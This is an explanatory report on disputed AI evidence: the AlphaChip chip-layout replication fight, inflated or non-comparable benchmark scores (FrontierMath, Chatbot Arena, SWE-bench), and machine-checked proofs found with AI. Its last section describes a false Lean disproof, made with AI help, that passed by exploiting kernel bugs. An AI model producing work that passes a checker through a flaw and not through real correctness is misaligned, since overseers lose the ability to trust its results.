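Markov also cites allegations of fraud from a lawsuit that a former Google employee brought over his dismissal. Goldie and colleagues deny the allegations and quote a sworn statement that the former employee told a Google investigator he had no evidence for his suspicion. A baseline can be weak without fraud, since researchers usually know their own method far better than competing ones.

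### The San Diego study

Chung-Kuan Cheng and Andrew Kahng, of the University of California, San Diego, led the main outside attempt at replication. They had helped write RePlAce, so they too had a stake in the result. For *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), they and their colleagues worked out how the missing parts of Google's code behaved and wrote their own annealing program. They tested three public designs: Ariane (133 macros), BlackParrot (220) and MemPool Group (324), each laid out for two manufacturing technologies, 45 nm and the more modern 12 nm.

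Annealing had a lower proxy cost than AlphaChip in four of the six cases and shorter wires in five, while AlphaChip had less total lateness in four. For BlackParrot at 45 nm, AlphaChip's layout needed 36.8 metres of wire, compared with 25.9 for a human expert's and 23.1 for one from a commercial Cadence program. Annealing had the lower proxy cost on all 17 older circuits.

Cheng and colleagues also questioned whether proxy cost is a good measure of layout quality. Among 15 good layouts of one design, the rank correlation between proxy cost and final wirelength was only 0.26, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. The correlation was 0.05 for both power and total lateness. Goldie and colleagues object that the study left out layouts with a proxy cost above 0.9, which included most of its own results. Their objection is reasonable, because correlations tend to shrink when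 all the examples are similar. But if proxy cost can't be used to rank good layouts, annealing's wins on it are also weak evidence that annealing produces better layouts.

### Could the outsiders have done what Google asked?

Goldie and colleagues say that the San Diego team skipped pre-training, used too little computing power, stopped training early and tested outdated technology.

Pre-training is the most serious of these. Goldie and colleagues compare the study to testing a Go program that has never seen a game of Go. They say the released code always allowed pre-training, since it only means running the program on several designs. But the outsiders had neither Google's 20 practice blocks nor the trained weights, the numbers that store what AlphaChip has learned. In June 2023 Google still stated in its repository that the pre-trained model "cannot be shared at this time". It also wrote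 in its guide that on Ariane, training from scratch matched or beat the published pre-trained results. The San Diego team could have pre-trained on their own designs, but their later work showed that this gives worse results than using Google's weights. So Goldie and colleagues were right that the 2023 study had not tested their full method, but no outsider could have tested it at the time.

The complaint about computing power is weaker. The study used 8 graphics processors instead of 16, and 26 "collectors" instead of 512. Collectors are the processes that try out layouts for AlphaChip to learn from. Google's engineers had recommended the eight-processor set-up in 2022, and according to the San Diego team, the same engineers' results show that extra collectors make training faster but not better. Still, the team could have rented more computing power. At the cloud prices it quotes, a 64-hour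 run with eight graphics processors and 256 collectors costs about $2,100.

The San Diego team could also have trained for longer. Goldie and colleagues point out that the training curves had not levelled off in four of the six cases. Markov replies that the instructions in Google's repository never included training until the curves levelled off. But the 2021 paper did include a rule to stop after two hours without an improvement of at least 0.5%. Markov adds that when the team later trained for longer, some chip measurements improved and others got worse, but the results of the comparisons did not change.

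Google's TPUs are made with 7 nm or smaller processes, and Goldie and colleagues say that no open designs exist for the newest processes. The one 7 nm design that Google had released lacked the timing and layout data needed to measure a finished chip. An open academic version of 7 nm technology did exist, and the San Diego team had already adapted it for their tests but reported no results from it.

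Goldie and colleagues also complained about a lack of openness. They say they asked more than ten times for the processed circuit files behind the San Diego results at 45 nm and never received them.

### *Nature*'s decision

In September 2023, *Nature* added a note to the 2021 paper warning readers that its performance claims were in question, and began a second peer review. The article that had introduced the paper in *Nature* was retracted by its author. A year later, the journal removed the note and published an addendum by the Google researchers. Goldie and colleagues quote one of the journal's editors as writing that there was "little that actually needs correcting". Markov says the addendum addressed none of the major concerns and added only one more secret TPU block.

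The editorial decision did not replicate Google's results, but at about the same time Google released AlphaChip's trained weights, which gave outsiders something new to run.

### The rerun with Google's weights

The San Diego team repeated their study using the weights, 256 collectors and twice the suggested amount of training, and added 7 nm designs. An engineering journal accepted the result, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, in December 2025. These are its figures for BlackParrot at 45 nm:

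| Method | Wire (metres) | Total lateness (ns) | Proxy cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip from scratch | 47.8 | 1,203 | 1.057 | 57 hours |
| AlphaChip with Google's weights | 33.2 | 1,487 | 0.970 | 64 hours |
| Simulated annealing | 28.9 | 3,013 | 0.878 | 11 hours |
| RePlAce | 26.9 | 868 | 1.151 | 19 minutes |
| Cadence program | 23.1 | 356 | 1.024 | 20 minutes |
| Human expert | 25.9 | 322 | 1.263 | Under 12 hours |

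Google's weights reduced wire length by 31%, so pre-training seems to matter. Some of that reduction may be luck, since the 2023 run from scratch, with older code, had needed only 36.8 metres. On an enlarged version of Ariane with 532 macros, AlphaChip failed completely from scratch but succeeded with the weights. On BlackParrot, it still needed more wire than every rival, even with the weights.

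The proxy cost column is almost useless for predicting timing, because the human layout has the least lateness despite having the worst proxy cost, and annealing has the most lateness despite having the best.

Annealing had a lower proxy cost than AlphaChip with Google's weights in six of the nine combinations of design and technology, and shorter wires in seven. AlphaChip had less total lateness in more than half, and it had the lower proxy cost on MemPool Group, the largest design, in all three technologies. AlphaChip and annealing are therefore closer than either side's summary suggests. The Cadence program is a bigger problem for Google, because it produced the shortest wires in eight of the nine cases and usually finished within about an hour. Goldie and colleagues had objected that the program came out years after their method and might have built on it. The updated study tested a 2019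 version on one design and got similar results.

Newer tests did not support one of the team's earlier criticisms. In 2023 the team had found that AlphaChip used up to 10% less wire when given starting positions from commercial software, a step the 2021 paper had not mentioned. With newer code and a 7 nm design, the starting positions made no clear difference.

### When a rerun fails

A poor result from rerunning a method does not by itself show whether the original claim is wrong or the rerun was flawed. A single poor run of AlphaChip is even weaker evidence than usual, because its training sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on the same machine with identical settings.

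Replicators can best check their set-up by first reproducing a result that the claimant has already published. Google had published a proxy cost of 0.787 for its 7 nm version of Ariane, where lower is better. The San Diego team got 0.772 from scratch and 0.761 with Google's weights, both slightly better than Google's score, so it is hard to blame their results on a faulty installation. Annealing scored 0.750 on the same design, a lead too small to mean much, but its layout also had about 14% less wire.

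That check covers only one design, and only its proxy cost. To repeat the comparisons of 2021, outsiders would have needed much more:

| Needed | Released | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Most of AlphaChip, in January 2022 | Source code for two key parts; the 2021 annealing program |
| Test data | One design, Ariane | The five TPU blocks, or disguised versions of them |
| Trained weights | In August 2024 | The 20 practice blocks |
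| Baseline settings | RePlAce's version and main settings; a description of the annealing | Who the human designers were and how long they worked |
| Computing budget | Hardware and hours in 2021; different advice later | One agreed budget for a fair test |

The practice blocks matter because without them nobody can check how closely they resembled the five test blocks.

Google had good commercial reasons to keep its TPU designs secret, but it could also have run all the baselines on public designs. Patrick Madden, a chip-design researcher, told *Communications of the ACM* that public benchmarks exist because everybody has a "secret sauce". Companies can run their private methods on open designs and compare the results. Google used the one public design in its 2021 paper only to compare versions of its own method.

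The reruns therefore show that AlphaChip's advantage did not carry over to public designs when competing methods were run well, which is a serious failure for a paper that presented a general advance in chip design. They do not show that the 2021 figures were false, and a separate team at Google reproduced the original results before releasing the code. According to Cheng and colleagues, nobody outside the company had published a successful reproduction by November 2025. Research on the approach continues. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) credits AlphaChip with introducing it, but criticises how inefficiently AlphaChip learns from its attempts.

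### Layouts in Google's own chips

Google's other evidence is that it manufactures chips with AlphaChip's layouts. Goldie and colleagues count 10 of these layouts in a 2020 TPU design, 15 in a 2021 design and 25 in a 2022 design. Markov suggests that Google may simply be using its own product on blocks that don't affect a chip's speed. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd, because efficient TPUs are worth far more to Google than a research paper. They are probably right that the TPU team would not accept bad layouts to please colleagues, and the team seems to have been satisfied with the early layouts, since it used more in each later design.

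Production use is good evidence that AlphaChip can produce layouts fit for a real chip. AlphaChip may also save a lot of time. CHIPS Alliance's *How Google is Applying Machine Learning to Macro Placement*, a report of a Google talk, says that AlphaChip took 24 hours on a TPU layout that would take an engineer six to eight weeks. Its layout used 3% less wire but broke 23 more design rules. None of this shows that AlphaChip was better than the alternatives Google could have used, such as a well-tuned annealing program.

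In May 2020, Google compared AlphaChip with commercial software on 20 TPU blocks. Engineers ranked the layouts without knowing which method had produced each one, and seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial program by 13 blocks to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with the rest tied. The comparison was carefully designed, and its result could be consistent with San Diego's, since AlphaChip had been trained on TPU blocks but not on the public designs. But licence terms prevent Google from publishing the details, so outsiders cannot check how well Google ran the rival programs.

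Google also has not said how many blocks it tried AlphaChip on. If engineers used 25 of its layouts, that would be impressive if Google had tried it on 30 blocks, but not if Google had tried it on 300, because engineers would have chosen other layouts for most of them.

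## Benchmark scores: FrontierMath, chatbot rankings and tests of real work

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them. Companies often report scores without saying whether they ran the model with far more computing power than customers get, picked the best of many versions, or tested a version they never released. Google's count of AlphaChip layouts left out the same kind of detail.

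### OpenAI's 25% on FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its unreleased model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath. Earlier models had solved about 2%. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI kept the problems unpublished so that models would not be trained on them.

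Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, however, explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark, and had copies of them and of most of the solutions. The contract barred Epoch AI from naming OpenAI without permission, which came only shortly before the o3 announcement. Even then, Epoch AI disclosed the funding but not that OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was funding the work.

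These details came out in early 2025, after a post titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* appeared on the forum LessWrong. Epoch AI replied there that it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the problems. It also mentioned a holdout set, 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would never receive, but was still finalising it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's report was accurate but said that Epoch AI "can't vouch for it" until it had run its own test on the holdout set.

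OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. On 18 April, Epoch AI published its test of the released model, which scored about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

### Why the two scores differed

Luck is the easiest explanation to test. If a model solves a proportion *p* of *n* problems, the standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary by chance, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). OpenAI had used 180 problems and Epoch AI 290.

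| | Score | Problems | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2024 | 25% | 180 | 3.2 points |
| Epoch AI, April 2025 | 10% | 290 | 1.8 points |

For two independent scores, the standard error of the difference is √(3.2² + 1.8²), or about 3.7 points. The 15-point gap is about four times that, which would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 comparisons. The later problem set was an updated version of the earlier one, so the scores were not independent. This overlap strengthens the conclusion, because an unusually easy batch of shared questions raises both scores, so the difference between them varies less.

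If the 290 problems were harder on average than the 180, that too could explain only part of the difference, assuming the larger set contained nearly all of the smaller one. A score of 10% on 290 problems is 29 correct answers. Even if all 29 were among the original 180 problems, the released model would have solved only 16% of that set.

The model had also changed. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 on a different benchmark before its release, said that the public version "is a different model" and that every released version used less computing power. But OpenAI had published two figures in December, and the lower one, which received much less attention, matched what Epoch AI found in April. If the unreleased model already scored about 10% under more ordinary conditions, the change of model need not account for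 much of the difference between OpenAI's higher figure and Epoch AI's result.

The remaining explanation is that the test conditions differed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a better scaffold or more computing time per problem, and says that Epoch AI took no part in OpenAI's tests. Results for o3-mini, a smaller model, provide some support for this. According to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, o3-mini scored 20% when OpenAI gave it eight tries at each problem and 32% with a tool for running Python code, but 11% in Epoch AI's run. Epoch AI's standard set-up also lets models run Python, so the tool alone is unlikely to account for the difference. The most likely explanation for o3 is that OpenAI used much more computing on each problem, perhaps with some help from the other changes. Only OpenAI can confirm this, because it has the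 records of the December runs.

### Did OpenAI's copies matter?

Contamination means that test questions or answers have got into a model's training data. Epoch AI's April result is evidence against large-scale contamination in the released o3. OpenAI had the solutions to most of the problems in that test too, and a model that had memorised them should have scored far more than 10%.

The holdout later made a direct comparison possible. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives separate results for GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model from March 2026, on problems whose solutions OpenAI had and problems whose solutions it did not. (Tier 4 is a later set of research-level problems, and Tiers 1–3 are the original benchmark.)

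| | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch AI held them back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

If OpenAI had trained the model on the solutions, the first column should be higher in both rows. It is lower for Tier 4, and neither difference is statistically significant. The comparison could still miss a modest advantage, because with only 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, the gap would have to be about 15 points to be statistically significant.

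### Wrong problems and a nearly perfect score

FrontierMath had a different fault. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released a corrected version a month later. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, scores went up and the rankings stayed broadly similar.

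Comparisons between models were therefore more reliable than the scores themselves. The errors also cast doubt on estimates of what models could not do. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that, over 32 runs of GPT-5 on the benchmark, the share of problems it solved at least once seemed to level off below 50%. Errors in the answer key may explain part of that limit, since running a model more times does not help it match a wrong answer.

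Outsiders had little chance of finding the errors. Epoch AI could not share OpenAI's problems with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission, and it had published only a dozen examples. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* had argued in 2025 that readers who cannot see the problems cannot tell whether a rise from 30% to 60% would mean that the model was reasoning much better or that it was solving problems that were easier than their authors thought.

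By September 2026, AI models could solve nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, or 40 of its 41 private problems, so a better model could solve at most one more. OpenAI ran this test itself and reported the model's highest score across all effort levels. It also reported 87.8%, or 36 of 41, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. This agrees with the 88% that Epoch AI measured on its own standard scaffold, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

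OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* benchmark. For a newer collection of unsolved problems, Epoch AI promises that any company can pay to use the programs that check solutions, on the same terms.

### The Llama 4 that Meta did not release

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download, and advertised its second place on Chatbot Arena. Visitors to this website type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMArena, which ran the site and has since renamed itself Arena, turns the votes into ratings much like those of chess players. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests.

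The version in second place was "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which Meta had tuned for conversation. After users noticed this, LMArena added the downloadable version. It came 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

Meta had used the word "experimental", and the rules did not forbid customised versions, as Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges. But LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had optimised the model for human preference. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*.

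Voters may have liked the experimental version partly for how its answers looked. LMArena can adjust its ratings statistically for features such as length and formatting. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reported that the experimental version fell from second to fifth with this adjustment. So presentation explains some of its lead, but fifth is still far above 32nd. The adjustment may miss other things that voters like, such as friendliness, or the tuning may have improved the content too.

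### Twenty-seven private entries

Meta had also been trying out other versions. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) sampled contests from the site between January and March 2025 and identified 27 unreleased models from Meta and ten from Google competing under false names. LMArena gave companies the scores privately, so a company could release its best version without disclosing the others' scores. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

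Publishing only the best of several scores can inflate a model's rating even if all the versions tested are identical. Suppose a company enters 27 copies of a model whose true rating is 1,300. Each copy's measured rating is off by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 10 points, which corresponds to a 95% confidence interval of about ±20. On average, the highest of the 27 ratings will be about two standard deviations too high, so if the company publishes only that one, it can expect to report about 1,320.

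Singh and colleagues tried a small version of this on the real site. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena objected that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the scores gave no evidence of a real difference. That is correct, but nobody had claimed that the copies differed, and a company that could publish either score would choose 1,069.

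LMArena's better reply was that the advantage from luck shrinks once the company releases the winning copy, because new visitors vote on it without knowing its earlier score. In the example above, the new votes alone would put it at about 1,300. If it collects as many votes after release as before, its combined rating will be about 1,310, and further votes will bring it closer to 1,300. In its response to the paper, LMArena estimated the advantage at about 11 points for the best of 50 versions with 3,000 votes. A model with an 11-point lead wins about 51.6% of contests, which is hardly noticeable.

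The paper's simulation found a much larger gain, about 100 points from testing ten versions, although elsewhere the paper gives about 50 points for 20. LMArena said that these numbers depended on how much the simulated versions varied, and that Singh and colleagues had chosen this arbitrarily. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, added that the simulation had mixed up the effect of choosing a lucky score with that of choosing a better model, which benchmarks are partly meant to help companies do.

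Now suppose the 27 versions in the example really do differ, with true ratings spread around 1,300 with a standard deviation of 20 points. The measurement error is still 10 points. The version with the highest score will then score about 1,345 on average, and its true rating will be about 1,336. About 36 points of its 45-point lead over the average version are real, and about 9 are luck.

But it is real only in the sense that visitors to Chatbot Arena prefer that version. If the versions differ mainly in style, a company that tests 27 of them will find the style that voters like best, and new votes will confirm the choice. New votes correct for luck but not for this selection by style, and the Llama 4 case suggests that the selection matters more than luck.

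Companies can also train on the questions visitors ask. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data. When they increased the share of Chatbot Arena data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They found limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to live voting. Still, the experiment shows that training on similar questions can raise a score substantially even if the test questions haven't leaked.

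LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It said that anyone could enter several versions of a model and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere. Singh and colleagues had found no private entries from academic laboratories, and suspected that those laboratories did not know private entries were allowed.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. Its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* now requires a company that wants a score at launch to confirm in writing that the version on the site is identical to the one it will release. A score from private testing stays "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the released model. These rules address the Llama 4 problem and remove most of the effect of luck on scores. Companies can still test many versions and keep the unsuccessful scores private, which was Willison's main objection to LMArena's first reply. Publishing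 the number of versions each company tried would at least let readers do the calculation above.

### Same benchmark, different test

Two companies can report scores on the same benchmark after giving their models quite different tests. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, describes how this happens with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in fixing faults in real software. The post's author had also written OpenAI's explanation of why the company no longer trusted that benchmark.

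| Models | Tasks | Set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | Command line, file editor and planning tool |
| Claude 4 | 500 | No planning tool; reasoning mode off |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 500 | Reasoning mode on; average of 25 runs |
| OpenAI, from o3-mini | 477 | Average of 4 runs |
| Gemini 3 | Apparently 500 | Command line, file tool and submit tool; average of 10 runs |

Some of these differences matter more than others. Averaging 25 runs instead of 4 makes a score steadier but does not push it up or down, while dropping tasks can. A model that solves 400 of OpenAI's 477 tasks scores 83.9%, but its score on the full set of 500 could be anywhere from 80%, if it failed the other 23, to 84.6%, if it solved them all. Turning on the reasoning mode or changing how the final answer is chosen can have a much bigger effect. On AIME, a mathematics competition, OpenAI used the most common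 of 64 answers to each question for o1, and of 8 answers for o3. By GPT-5 it had apparently stopped doing this and had given the model tools.

The post attributes many of these changes to the rush before a launch, when a company that planned ten runs may lose three to technical problems and report only five. It proposes that outside organisations run the tests, and that companies agree on common set-ups in the meantime. If a company thinks its model needs special tools to do well, the outside testers could report scores both with and without them.

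Outside testers change their methods too. In November 2025, Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens on FrontierMath because more models were running out. It then retested only some recent, strong models. Earlier that year, it scored Grok 4 at 2% on Tier 4 in a run where connection errors affected 8 of the 48 problems and usually counted as failures. Epoch AI publishes a list of such changes and errors, so readers can at least see which scores not to compare.

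OpenAI's September 2026 announcement shows that company tables still need this kind of care. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. It discloses in footnotes that two settings were changed for this test, in a way it says better matches real use, and that the Claude scores in the same table for a computer-aided design test come from a version that Anthropic had modified in three ways.

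The announcement also contains a useful check for contamination. On ExploitBench, which asks models to turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100%. Descriptions of those flaws, and sometimes the attacks, may have been in Astra's training data. OpenAI therefore built a similar test from flaws at most three months old, and Astra scored 39%. The older GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%.

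The new flaws may have been harder to exploit, so the drop alone does not measure contamination. One way to check would be to test a model whose training ended before either set of flaws became public. If it also did much worse on the new ones, difficulty would explain at least part of the drop. Astra is clearly better than its predecessor on both sets, but someone who saw only the 100% score would have greatly overestimated its performance on new flaws.

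### Office tasks and freelance projects

Many older benchmarks are no longer informative because the best models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the usual recipe as text-only tasks that take an expert a few hours and are easy to mark, and calls it obsolete. It recommends dropping at least one of these features, for instance by setting tasks that take longer or are harder to mark.

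In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher gave AI agents three tasks that the institute's staff had done, most of them close to the researcher's own job, and judged the results subjectively. Such tasks resemble what an employer would want done, but three tasks chosen and judged by one person are weak evidence about other jobs.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on paid freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and data analysis. Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. When researchers introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, reports that the researchers tested three newer models themselves in July 2026, and that Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 16.1% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and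 GPT-5.5 on 6.3%.

Fable 5 had a much smaller lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend* gives it about 162.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro 161.7, with margins of error that overlap almost completely. The two comparisons are not exactly equivalent, because GPT-5.5 Pro uses more computing than the ordinary GPT-5.5. A combined score can hide a large difference on one kind of work, so the Remote Labor Index is a better guide for choosing a model for freelance projects.

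The July scores on the Remote Labor Index came from the benchmark's creators, who had no model of their own in the comparison. That matters more for this index than for FrontierMath, where a computer marks the answers. Whoever runs the index chooses the agent's tools and time limits and needs people to judge the results. Those judges may be more generous if they know whose model they are judging. When a company quotes a score on the index for its own model, readers need to know who ran the agent and who judged its work.

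## Mathematical results found with AI: checkable proofs and disputed credit

Anyone can mechanically check some AI outputs, called certificates, without relying on a human judge or trusting whoever produced them. A certificate can settle whether a mathematical result is correct but not who found it, which was the subject of several disputes in 2026.

### Seeds from a clock

Many of the digital signatures that secure the web rely on elliptic curves, equations whose constants someone has to choose. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of curves, each derived by a public procedure from a 20-byte number called a seed. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation. Some people suspected that the NSA had tried many seeds until it found a curve that only it could break.

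According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best explanation had been that Jerry Solinas of the NSA made the seeds from a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", whose exact wording nobody remembered. Anthropic announced that its AI, Claude, had found that the seeds actually came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock.

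Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, describes writing a separate program to verify this. For the widely used curve P-256, the check has three steps:

1. Start drand48 with the number 871696354, which is how computers record 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, in seconds since the start of 1970.
2. Take the output 20 bytes at a time, and reject any group that does not give a valid curve.
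3. Compare the valid ones with the published seed. The 1,842nd group matches it.

This is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds. Even with 10,000 groups for each second, the method could produce only about 6 × 10¹¹ seeds, out of about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible ones. The chance that any of them would match a given published seed by luck is less than one in 10³⁶.

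Finding the answer was much harder than checking it. A searcher had to guess which generator the NSA had used, how the agency had started it and how it had turned the output into seeds, and then try millions of starting times. A checker needs one starting time and 1,842 groups of bytes. Anthropic's headline credits Claude, while Valsorda's post credits ten named people with solving the riddle. Rerunning drand48 cannot show how they and Claude divided the work, because the check gives the same result whoever made the guess.

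The method produces about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and nobody knows why the rest were left out, so the NSA could have had some choice. Valsorda estimates that being free to pick any second in those two years and any of the first 16 candidates would have given it barely 30 bits of freedom, or about a billion options. The technique that critics had proposed for planting a weak curve needed 70 bits, or about 10²¹ options, so the discovery rules that technique out.

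### How Lean checks a proof

In principle, readers can verify a theorem by checking its written proof, but experts may spend months on a long proof and still miss a mistake. A formal proof spells out every step so that a computer can check it. Formal proofs used to be rare. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In 2026, AI systems began producing formal proofs of major theorems in days.

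Most of these are in Lean, a programming language that the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. A theorem in Lean begins with its statement, followed by the proof. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) starts beginners with `theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2`, where the statement, `2 = 2`, comes after the colon.

Lean stores the proof as a proof term, an object that the computer can inspect. Take the statement "if A and B are true, then B and A are true". A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of the whole statement is a function that takes such a pair and returns its two halves in the opposite order. To check it, Lean only has to confirm that the function turns any proof of "A and B" into a proof of "B and A". Proofs of hard theorems are much longer, but Lean checks them the same way.

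A small program called the kernel checks the proof term, and only the kernel has to be trusted. An AI can produce the term by any method, including blind guessing, because the kernel should reject a bad one.

Lean can also list a theorem's axioms, the assumptions it uses without proof. Most mathematics in Lean needs at most three standard ones. One lets mathematicians treat equivalent statements as equal, another does the same for equivalent objects, and the third lets them choose an element from any non-empty collection. Anyone relying on a proof should check this list, because Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, that completes any proof, even one that 2 = 3. If a proof uses `sorry`, it shows up among the axioms. Comparator, a checking tool listed on Reservoir, Lean's package index, lets the user specify which axioms to permit.

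### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which turns one complex number into another. The points where the result is zero control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Some of these zeros are at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all the others have a real part of exactly ½. Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, already contained this statement before anyone had proved it:

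| Part of the Lean statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | If *s* is a zero of the function |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | and is not −2, −4, −6 or another number in that series |
| `s ≠ 1` | and is not 1, where the function normally has no value |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of *s* is ½ |

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no conventional paper. Nobody could have read it all, but within about a day the people who maintain Lean and its library certified it as correct.

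The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds for accepting the proof. Experts had vetted the statement in Mathlib. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof file. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files was exactly Mathlib's statement and not a similar-looking one. Several kernels, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof. The exported file contained only the proof, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere with the check.

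The proof file is about 62 gigabytes, but checking it can be quick. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one kernel, con-leche, accepted it in 3 minutes 15 seconds on a large computer, and that another, nanoda, took about 28 minutes. Two older checkers gave no verdict because they did not support one feature of the proof. Sutherland recorded these results as "declined", which usefully distinguishes them from rejections.

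Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran further checks on the university's computers. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that every file compiled, that the theorems used only the three standard axioms, and that Lean's kernel and nanoda found no errors. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. It proves the same five theorems, including a more general hypothesis about related functions. Rubinstein also checked that version, and all six kernels he used accepted it.

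Rubinstein and Sutherland both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and Claude wrote con-leche under close human supervision. Claude's involvement would be a serious problem if the evidence were its opinion of the proof, but other people wrote nanoda and Lean's main kernel, and both mathematicians published what others need to repeat the checks. Someone who distrusts Anthropic entirely can download the file and run a checker that Anthropic didn't help write.

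That was not true of an earlier proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about doing mathematics in Lean, describes trying to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and running out of memory. Anthropic then provided temporary access to a machine with 500 gigabytes. A check on a machine supplied by the claimant is still useful, but it is less independent than one at Waterloo.

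### A false proof that passed

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an incorrect Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a version of nanoda accepted it.

de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the kernel had failed to check one part of an expression. Nanoda did check that part, but it had a different bug, which its developers had fixed a week before someone reported the one in Lean. The false proof exploited both. Kumar had made it with AI help, and could not rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

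In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, the logician Lawrence Paulson (2026) took this as evidence that second checkers are of little use. He knew of no case in which a second checker had caught a false proof that the first had accepted, and compared second checkers to a spare car that breaks down along with the main one. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI search of Lean's kernel had found several more bugs, and that nanoda caught all of them. That is fair evidence that a second checker helps, although the bugs came from a deliberate search, not from proofs that anyone had believed.

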